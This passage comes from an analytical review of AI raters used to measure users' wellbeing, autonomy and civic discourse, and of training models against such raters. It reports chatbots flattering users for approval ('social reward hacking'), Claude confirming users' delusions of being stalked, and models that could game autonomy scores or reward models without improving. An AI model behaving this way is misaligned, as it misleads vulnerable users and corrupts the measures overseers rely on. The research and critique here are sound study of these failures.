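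For students whose data hadn't been used to choose the AI scores, those scores added as much information as up to 6.3 average questions would, a large gain for a 19-question test. The questionnaire and AI scores together also explained more of the variation in students' own ratings of their suicidal intentions than the questionnaire alone did.

On artificial data, the gain was equivalent to 16 questions, but this is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini was told each imaginary student's level of depression before it wrote the texts, so another language model could probably detect that level more easily than it could in real writing.

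Even the real-data figure could be too high. The calculation assumes that the scores are related to one another only through depression. If they also share something else, such as a student's writing style, the total counts some of the same information more than once. The method avoids errors by human annotators, but it is still exposed to errors in self-report because the questionnaire defines the trait. An AI score that picked up depression that students hid when answering the questionnaire could therefore look uninformative.

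### Psychometric tests

Psychologists would rarely accept a new questionnaire only because it agrees with one other measure. Low, Mair and colleagues, in *Text Psychometrics*, argue that text-based scores should face the same range of tests, and that most studies check only whether a program predicts human labels. Several of these tests can reveal problems that a high correlation hides:

| Test | Question for an AI rater of life satisfaction |
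|---|---|
| Content validity | Does it recognize satisfaction in all its usual forms, such as "I wouldn't trade places with anyone"? |
| Convergent validity | Do its scores rise with other measures of life satisfaction? |
| Divergent validity | Do its scores differ from those for related qualities, such as cheerfulness? |
| Test–retest reliability | Does someone whose life hasn't changed get a similar score a month later? |
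| Criterion validity | Does it predict outcomes such as later health? |

The wellbeing model Kjell and colleagues trained did well on convergent validity but nearly failed on divergent validity, because it hardly distinguished harmony from life satisfaction. A company that used it to increase users' harmony would in practice increase something much more general.

Most of these tests compare a rater's scores with other measures, which may have the same faults. If a rater, a questionnaire and an interviewer all count politeness as contentment, the rater will pass the convergent test. Low and colleagues also measured content validity directly, by testing whether programs could recognize the many ways people express problems such as suicidal thoughts in crisis conversations and Reddit posts. This kind of test can find expressions that a rater misses even when it agrees closely with people on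 average.

### When an AI rater is better than its human yardstick

An ordinary agreement study counts every departure from the human labels as the AI rater's error, so the rater can never look better than those labels. Researchers can learn more by examining the disagreements. Suppose the AI rater and the annotators disagree on 100 comments, and experts judge these comments without knowing who gave which label. If the experts side with the AI rater on 70, it is probably closer to their standard than the annotators are. The experts' standard may be uncertain too, since even clinicians who graded the same AI-written notes agreed only moderately.

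Researchers can also alter texts in ways that shouldn't change a score, for example by adding an empty sentence to the Mill Lane speech. If people's scores for justification rise and the AI rater's don't, the AI rater is better in that respect, though not necessarily overall.

Outcomes allow a broader comparison, especially if researchers use the human and AI scores together. Suppose again that an AI score correlates with later health at 0.30 and a human rating does so at 0.24, and that the two correlate with each other at 0.39, the level of agreement in Hobbs and Ong's study. The best combination of the two would correlate with health at 0.33. The AI score would be the better single measure, but the human rating would still add information, so replacing people entirely would lose some accuracy.

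Many civic qualities have no agreed outcome to predict. People who think a personal story can justify a policy will prefer a different rater from people who want general evidence, and both groups may be applying their standards perfectly. An AI rater can apply either standard more consistently than tired annotators can, but whoever uses its scores has to choose the standard first.

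## Observational studies of chatbot users' wellbeing and autonomy

A company that wants to know whether its chatbot is good for users can most easily measure how long they chat and how often they click the thumbs-up button, but both measures can rise when the chatbot harms them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her boyfriend's late replies mean that he is cheating. She may thank the chatbot and keep writing if it confirms her suspicion, but close the window if it points out that late replies prove very little. A company that chose between these two versions of the chatbot by approval or time spent could end up with the one that misleads her. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) discuss this danger as "social reward hacking," in which a chatbot uses flattery or mirroring to win higher ratings.

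An AI rater can assess what happened in a conversation. It can also search millions of private chats for rare problems without employees reading them. But chats usually contain less direct evidence about wellbeing than survey answers do.

### Emotional cues and time spent

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 questions for an AI rater. Five are about whether a whole conversation suggests loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are about specific cues, such as a user expressing affection or the chatbot using a pet name. To save money, the researchers had the rater answer these only if it answered yes to a related broad question.

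The researchers applied the questions to more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, concentrating on people who used the voice mode heavily. Among about 6,000 such users who spoke mainly English, the majority rarely or never showed most of the cues. But a few showed them in over half of their conversations, which an average across all users would hide.

To compare the scores with self-report, Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 users, but only about 400 had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more cues, including affection and requests for support. Phang and colleagues report this as a difference between groups, so it doesn't establish how well the scores identify individuals. The match supports the scores as a measure of emotional use but not of wellbeing, because users who consider a chatbot a friend aren't necessarily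 better or worse off.

A 28-day trial came closer to testing wellbeing. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice, and to personal, practical or freely chosen topics. Participants had to chat for at least five minutes a day and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

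People assigned personal topics showed the most emotional cues. Yet for a given amount of use, they reported less dependence and problematic use than people who chose their own topics, although they were lonelier. The difference faded with longer use. A company that treated the cues as a measure of dependence would have misjudged these topics. The engaging voice produced more cues than the neutral one in the chatbot's replies, but not clearly more in what users said.

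People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier and socialized less at the end of the month. The correlation between time spent and change in social contact was −0.22, so time accounted for about 5% of the variation. Because people chose how much to chat beyond the minimum, the chatbot may not have caused the decline. People with little social contact at the start also used it slightly more, though the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. On average, participants became less lonely but socialized less. The trial had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so we can't tell whether these changes would have happened anyway. The trial doesn't prove that long use harms people, but it gives companies no reason to treat rising use as evidence of rising wellbeing.

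### Distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Most of the work took place at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

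In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. If they care deeply about wildlife, it could distort their value judgment by pressuring them to put economic needs first. If they are short of time and let it write their public comment, it could distort their action by misstating their position.

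A transcript rarely shows what people truly value or what they do afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. For beliefs, severe means the chatbot confirms a delusion or makes up information. For value judgments and actions, it means the user systematically leaves moral judgments or many personal decisions to the chatbot.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, and for the other two types in even fewer. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. It found moderate or severe potential of any type in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those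 about software.

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users it had "CONFIRMED" their belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them.

To check Opus's ratings, one person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, including four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. Opus gave the same level as the person in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient test, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe." With only one human labeler, it is also unclear how often two people would agree.

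A check on 50 conversations is too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.076%, which corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus mistakenly rated as severe just 0.7% of the conversations it read, about two-thirds of those 1,140 would be false alarms, and the check could easily miss an error rate that low. The first filter causes the opposite error, and in a separate test it removed about 12% of the conversations in which Opus found a moderate or severe problem. Sharma and colleagues present the results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

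A conversation with the potential for distortion may also do no harm. A doctor has similar power over a patient, who may be well served by it, and someone who asks Claude to word a difficult message to a sister may get exactly what they wanted to say. The researchers looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user ending a relationship because of a conspiracy theory or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. They consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But they developed the ratings with only a handful of real examples, so false alarms could also have made the figures too high.

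### When users approve of a distortion

Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up in conversations with a problem to the share in all rated conversations.

| Type of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
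| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

A user's rating can only reflect what they have noticed. Someone who immediately regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may click thumbs-down, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory doesn't know that anything went wrong and may be grateful. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting false beliefs that the chatbot has encouraged. Collecting more of them wouldn't help, because other misled users would make the same mistake.

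Part of this pattern may follow from the definitions. For value judgments and actions, the rater looks for users who defer to the chatbot, and people who write that they trust only its moral guidance presumably like it. This explains less about beliefs, where the rater looks mainly at whether the chatbot confirmed or invented something false. The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and some people may want to defer, even on reflection. The pattern appeared in every subject area, so it can't be fully explained by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than requests for computer code.

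These doubts matter more for explaining the behavior than for choosing a metric. Even if the chatbot's agreement didn't cause the approval, a company can't use high approval as evidence that its users are thinking for themselves.

Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a program trained to predict which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the model to choose from larger and larger sets of replies. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Thumbs-up ratings would suggest a worse result, but the preference model still offered users no real protection.

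A company could select replies by an autonomy score instead. But in the same test, the AI rater sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best." A chatbot trained to raise that score could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The models may have changed, more vulnerable people may have started using the thumbs buttons, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. A company that followed only the score couldn't tell these explanations apart.

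### Desired behavior in a crisis

Clinicians can judge some replies better than the user can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that the company developed with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas. If users believe aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for example, ChatGPT should take their fear seriously without affirming the belief. If users prefer ChatGPT to people, it should encourage human contact.

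An AI rater then scored replies for compliance with the guides, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians separately judged a smaller number of replies. The fourth column gives the reduction in noncompliant replies, calculated from the two columns before it.

| Area | Compliance before | Compliance after | Fewer failures, AI rater | Fewer undesired replies, clinicians |
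|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians found the GPT-5 update clearly better, but in all three areas they saw a smaller improvement than the AI rater measured. The two comparisons aren't equivalent, because the AI rater compared the update with the previous GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and to score it, so some of the increase in compliance may come from ChatGPT learning to meet the guides' criteria. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. It estimates that noncompliant replies fell by 65% to 80% in real conversations.

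Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, depends on the share of replies they considered undesirable, which OpenAI doesn't report. Kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54 if that share were half, and 0.09 to 0.28 if it were a fifth.

This disagreement also sets a minimum on how many of the clinicians' verdicts were unfavorable, because whenever two clinicians disagree, one of them has called the reply undesirable. At 77% agreement, 23% of pairs disagree, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts must be unfavorable. The AI rater found only 3% to 9% of the updated model's replies noncompliant. The agreement figures may cover replies from several models, but if clinicians disagreed as often about the updated model's replies, they must have judged them more harshly than the AI rater did.

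OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that small changes in measurement can greatly change such estimates.

### Checking chatbots for suicide risk

A more specific rubric can help clinicians agree. Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), tested VERA-MH, an open benchmark that rates whether a chatbot notices a possible risk of suicide, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. Raters can choose "best practice," "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm," or mark the question as not relevant.

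Bentley and colleagues had language models play users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. An AI rater based on GPT-4o reached 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, and three other models reached 0.77 to 0.82. GPT-4o's figure is higher than the clinicians' partly because a consensus of three is less noisy than one person's ratings. When the researchers counted GPT-4o as one more individual rater, overall agreement was 0.76, about the same as among the clinicians alone.

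That is strong agreement for such a sensitive subject, but the AI rater missed some of the most serious failures. Of the 106 ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm," it missed between 16 and 24, depending on the model. A company that relied on one such rater would overlook about a fifth of these failures.

The three clinicians also were not unanimous on a quarter of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The rubric probably contributes to this, because a single serious omission determines the rating. If one clinician thinks the chatbot encouraged the user to contact a friend and another doesn't, their ratings can be at opposite ends of the scale.

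The clinicians had trained together and received feedback during the study, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. All six worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that also employs the study's authors. The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' way of communicating at 2.9 out of 5 on average. Good agreement on these conversations may not carry over to conversations with real users, who often hint at suicidal thoughts without naming them.

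### Companies that measure themselves

Most of the evidence about real users comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company decides what counts as a problem in its own product, which AI rater to use and which results to publish. Both have published unfavorable results and released prompts for their raters. Outsiders can use these prompts on other conversations, but they can't check the published rates because the original conversations are private.

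Transluce, an independent research organization, avoided part of this problem in August 2026 by simulating more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with roleplay and creative writing about suicide. This supports the direction of change OpenAI reported, but not the size of its figures. Transluce still relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, and on both companies and Google DeepMind for special access to study the consumer apps.

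Most evaluations also concentrate on emergencies, as OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges. That benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, adds everyday subjects such as stress and difficult relationships, for which clinicians have fewer agreed rules. They can largely agree that a chatbot should ask a suicidal person about their safety, but not on whether it should encourage someone to leave an unhappy marriage.

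### Whose idea of flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark tries to measure how well AI models support a good life as a whole. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) asked 28 models 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100.

AI raters affect these scores less than the benchmark's purpose suggests. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and many come from exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. AI raters assigned expert roles, such as a financial professional, grade only the free-text answers. On the exam questions, o3, the best model, averaged 79 across the seven areas, while Meta's tiny Llama 3.2 1B, one of the worst, averaged 25. Their scores were much closer on free-text answers to questions written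 for each area, at 74 and 68, so the ranking depends mostly on what models know.

The choice of areas also affects the result. Five of the seven come from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, whose director, Tyler VanderWeele, later added a sixth, financial stability. VanderWeele regards religious community as a path to flourishing but not a main component of it. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, led the work and added faith as the seventh area with Barna, a research group that studies faith and culture. The benchmark combines the areas with a geometric mean, which penalizes a low score in any one. Because o3 scored only 43 on faith, leaving that area out would raise its total from 72 to 78.

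In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) later reduced the benchmark to 807 questions and scored the answers of 20 models twice, once under a general rubric and once under a Christian one. The average score fell from 78 under the general rubric to 61 under the Christian one. The faith score fell from 79 to 48, but the health score fell only from 80 to 75.

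One question came from someone struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical answer suggested journaling or therapy and noted that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. That answer did better under the general rubric than under the Christian one, which favored an answer that cited the Bible and recommended prayer.

Skytland and colleagues conclude that today's models have a secular outlook by default. The drop in scores under the Christian rubric is weak evidence for this, because its size also depends on how strict each rubric is. The change in ranking is more informative. Under the general rubric, two versions of xAI's Grok 4 tied for first place with 85 points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 83. When the same answers were scored under the Christian rubric, Qwen3 took first place with 70, and both Grok versions fell to 63. Neither version of the benchmark tests whether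 people who follow the advice flourish, and both papers leave comparison with human judges to future work.

The general rubric and Anthropic's measure of autonomy also embed views of the good. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so their ideal chatbot offers several perspectives without imposing a judgment. Advice loses points under the Christian rubric if it treats purpose as something people create for themselves. If a successful but unhappy professional asked how to find meaning, an answer that purpose comes from God would score well under that rubric, but Anthropic's rater could count it as imposing a value judgment. Some users would welcome that answer and others would resent it, so a company that scores every conversation with the same rubric will misjudge what is good for some of them.

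## Field experiments that rank social media feeds by AI-scored civic quality

An observational study can show that an AI score correlates with something good or bad, but not what would happen if a company acted on the score. Field experiments on social media come closer to showing that. Researchers use AI scores to reorder posts in some people's feeds, leave other people's feeds alone, and then survey both groups. The outcome is how readers feel, so a higher AI score doesn't count as a success by itself.

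### From survey questions to a ranking score

Jia, Lam and colleagues developed the method in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They started from eight variables that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes in surveys. These include dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity), support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship, and skepticism about facts that favor the other side. For each variable, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to rate how far a post promotes the attitude, then added up the eight scores.

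The researchers first tested the idea without AI. Annotators scored a prepared set of political posts by hand and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895). They then randomly assigned 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to different versions of the feed, or to no feed. Some versions moved high-scoring posts down, replaced them or added a warning. Others ranked posts by engagement, by date or for ideological balance. Compared with ranking by engagement, moving the posts down reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Animosity fell among both liberals and conservatives. Participants were no less satisfied or engaged, and they didn't see the changes as a threat to free speech.

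In the second study, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the manual scores. The third study repeated the experiment on 558 people using GPT-4's scores, and moving posts down again reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random reader of the reranked feed would be less hostile than a random reader of the engagement feed about 57% of the time.

This sequence tests how much a rater's errors matter for a particular use, which agreement studies leave open. GPT-4 and the annotators ordered many posts differently, yet the effect looked the same. But the margin of error would be about ±0.17 even if all 558 people had been in just two equal groups, so GPT-4's mistakes could have halved the effect without the study detecting it.

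### Ten days on X

Readers in those studies saw a prepared feed, not their own. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the method on people's real X feeds. *Science* published the study the following year. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts and sent it to the researchers' server, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation. A small model picked out the political posts, and GPT-3.5 answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The server flagged posts that got at least four yes answers, and these made up about a tenth of everything participants saw.

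The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them than their control group. In a parallel experiment, it added flagged posts to some participants' feeds, so they saw 23% more of them than their control group.

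Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the other party on a thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American polarization. At that rate, the margin of error on the first result runs from a few months of change to almost six years.

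Participants who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in the survey afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored posts on eight attitudes, but the reranking significantly changed only one of these in participants, namely feelings toward the other party.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of ranking by AI score from the effect of showing less politics. If other posts filled the gaps evenly, moving the flagged posts down cut the political share of an average feed from 32% to about 25%. A comparison group with the same number of political posts moved down at random would have shown how much GPT-3.5's choices mattered. The researchers found that people whose political posts more often expressed partisan animosity ended the study colder toward the other party. That suggests the content mattered, but those people may have differed in other ways.

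GPT-3.5 may also have had a political bias. It flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats' feeds, though the posts themselves may have differed. The human checks that Piccardi and colleagues cite come from the earlier work with GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5. A survey of readers can show that reranking worked despite such a bias, but not that the ranking was fair to the posts' writers.

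Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which researchers ran with the platforms' owner, Meta, found no effect on polarization. Those experiments changed feeds in other ways, such as by showing posts in chronological order or reducing posts from like-minded sources. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the results are compatible, because changing a feed's ideological mix often does little while targeting hostility has a measurable effect. If he is right, this is a good argument for AI raters, since a platform can't target hostility in millions of posts without an automated way to read them.

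### Five rankers on three platforms

Ten days is too short to show whether such effects last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer experiment. They tested three entries from a contest they held for ranking algorithms, plus two rankers of their own, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five rankers or to a control group. A browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, although three of the rankers started about a month late.

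The table shows each ranker's effect in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less polarization or a worse reported experience, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Ranker | What it does | Who or what judges quality | Polarization | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves constructive posts and comments up | Jigsaw's AI classifiers | −0.015 | −0.025 |
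| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves hostile ones down | Jigsaw's AI classifiers | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | GPT-4o | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties | GPT-4o-mini | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Adds posts from reliable news outlets | Human ratings by NewsGuard and Ad Fontes | −0.044* | −0.068* |

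Add News, the ranker with the largest effect on polarization, was the only one that didn't use AI to judge quality. It used a language model only to match stories to each person's interests.

### How bridging-based ranking works

Bridging-based ranking favors content that appeals to people who usually disagree. Community Notes does this with ratings from real users, whereas the rankers in the challenge had to predict the appeal from the text. Diverse Approval had GPT-4o-mini score, from 1 to 5, how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post, and used posts that scored at least 3 with both. Nobody systematically validated those scores, so the ranker's small effect could mean that the idea doesn't work or that GPT-4o-mini's scores were inaccurate.

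The two Uprank rankers assess qualities of the writing itself using Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score comments for toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw later added experimental classifiers for "bridging attributes," which it trained by fine-tuning a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on human ratings of 11,973 comments from sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

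Uprank Bridging ranks posts by the average of six attributes: reasoning, personal story, compassion, curiosity, respect and affinity, which means referring to shared interests or outlooks. The version with a penalty uses

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation (treating people as inferior or as outsiders). "Toxicity" covers general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

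Suppose a town is debating whether to cut a school bus. A retired driver writes, "I drove that route for ten years and knew every family on it. Anyone who votes to cut it doesn't care about children." A neighbor writes, "I see why people worry about the cost. How much would cutting it save?" The driver's comment might get 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity. The neighbor's might get 0.5, 0.1 and 0 on the same measures. Uprank Bridging would rank the driver's comment first, with 0.6 to the neighbor's 0.5. With the penalty, the neighbor's comment would rank first, with 0.45 to the driver's 0.25.

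On test data, the classifiers scored a comment that had a given bridging attribute above one that lacked it 86% to 96% of the time. A seventh attribute, nuance, reached 88%, higher than affinity, curiosity or reasoning, but Stray and colleagues dropped it because it mostly tracked comment length. Reasoning and personal stories also take more words than a slogan, so scores for some of the remaining attributes may partly reflect length too.

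Perspective's original toxicity score has a longer record, which *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines in a review of 241 papers. The service scores only the first 501 characters of each text, without the surrounding conversation. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publicly documenting every change. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A platform that tracked its debates with Perspective could have mistaken such an update for a sudden improvement in civility.

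Jigsaw will shut down Perspective on December 31, 2026, and won't help users move to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Unless Jigsaw releases the models, outside researchers won't be able to rerun the two Uprank rankers or find out what else their scores measured.

### What changed in readers

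Polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankers. A random person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. The effect was small partly because the extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Their phones still showed the ordinary feeds.

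The polarization index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points from about 40, just short of statistical significance. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Someone who grows to dislike both parties equally counts as less polarized, and not everyone would consider that an improvement. Piccardi and colleagues' figure of 2.1 degrees measures only warmth toward the other party, so it isn't directly comparable to the 1.5-point change.

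Luck could also explain some of the result. Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and if these were independent, at least one would show an effect this strong by chance about one time in five. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, but they share a control group, so if that group happened to become more polarized, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization. The similar finding on X makes a small real effect more likely than not.

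The evidence is weaker still for the AI-scored rankers alone. Without Add News, the average effect falls to about 0.022 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.025. Uprank Bridging had no significant effect, while the version with a penalty for hostility did. But the difference between these two rankers is 0.027, with a margin of error of about ±0.04, so the experiment can't establish that the penalty improved the result.

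Most other outcomes didn't change significantly, including wellbeing, empathy for the other party, news knowledge and support for political violence. The wellbeing estimate is precise enough that an effect larger than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely. Add News was meant to increase knowledge, but people who received it were no better at telling true headlines from altered ones. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

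People's reported experience of social media worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that Challenging Stereotypes may have removed posts people valued. A platform that judged rankers only by polarization would choose Add News, which worsened people's experience the most.

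Platforms seem to lose little engagement when feeds are reranked this way. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent or in reposts and likes. Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. They present these as averages for all five rankers, but the figures match those for the two Uprank rankers alone. When the five separate results are averaged, use falls by 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit and rises by 0.13 on X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute, so the effect depends on both the ranker and the platform.

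Surveys of how people feel about the other party test a ranking better than the ranking's own scores do, but they are still a proxy for civic quality, which is broader. Many political scientists worry that hostility between parties weakens support for democratic rules, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that others find limited evidence of this.

### Posts that nobody wrote for the ranker

The people who wrote the posts in these feeds didn't know an AI rater was scoring them, and the experiments changed too few feeds for anyone to notice a difference in readership. They therefore had no reason to write for the rater, and the experiments tested only selection among existing posts. The two Uprank rankers also usually chose from only about 50 posts at a time, so those posts would rarely have included one that badly fooled the classifiers.

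Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. Politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach more readers, and users who became less polarized might share less divisive posts. But writers could also keep their message and add wording that the classifiers score highly, much as companies already adapt web pages for AI search. The retired bus driver could begin with "I respect everyone who has commented here" and end with "Can someone help me understand this?", which might raise the bridging score without making the accusation any fairer.

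The penalty for hostility would make this harder, except for writers who can insult people indirectly. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge. If a ranking penalized open insults, writers could therefore learn to use hints that their supporters understand but classifiers fail to detect. Add News is less exposed to this problem because its ratings apply to whole outlets, so a reporter can't raise them by adding a polite sentence.

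To test whether writers adapt to the ranking, a platform could tell a random half of its most active writers how it works. After a few months, it could show one group of readers posts by the informed writers and another group posts by the uninformed writers, then survey both groups. If the informed writers' posts scored higher but left readers no warmer toward the other party, the writers would have learned to raise their scores without improving the debate.

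## Training experiments in which a model is optimized against an AI rater

AI companies also use AI raters to train language models. Training changes a model in whatever way raises its scores, so the model adapts to the score from the start, unlike the people whose posts were ranked in the field experiments. Researchers can track both the score and a separate measure of quality during training. Most of these experiments concern mathematics, medical advice and science rather than wellbeing or public debate, but they are the most direct test of whether an AI score still reflects quality when a model is optimized to raise it.

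### How a rubric becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. In the rubric-based version, every question comes with its own list of criteria. Suppose a parent asks how to care for a toddler with a fever, and the rubric has four criteria of equal weight: the answer mentions fluids, warns against aspirin, says when to call a doctor and uses clear language. Training repeats three steps:

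1. The model writes a group of answers to the question, often 8 or 16.
2. An AI rater decides which criteria each answer meets. The share it meets is the answer's reward.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

If four answers score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first. This happens even if the rater gave the first answer extra credit by mistake, for example because it counted "keep an eye on her" as advice about when to call a doctor.

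In mathematics, a program can often compare each answer with an answer key. Medical advice has no answer key, and people can't grade fast enough, so an AI model rates the answers instead. Even a small experiment with 256 answers per step produces 76,800 answers in 300 steps. Cost is a reason to use a weaker rater. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini for training because Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger rater it used for checking, costs 20 times as much.

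An older method takes its rewards from a preference model, usually called a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when a language model is optimized against one. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones that had learned from its verdicts supplied the rewards. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. When the optimization consisted of picking the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula

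score = d × (α − β × d)

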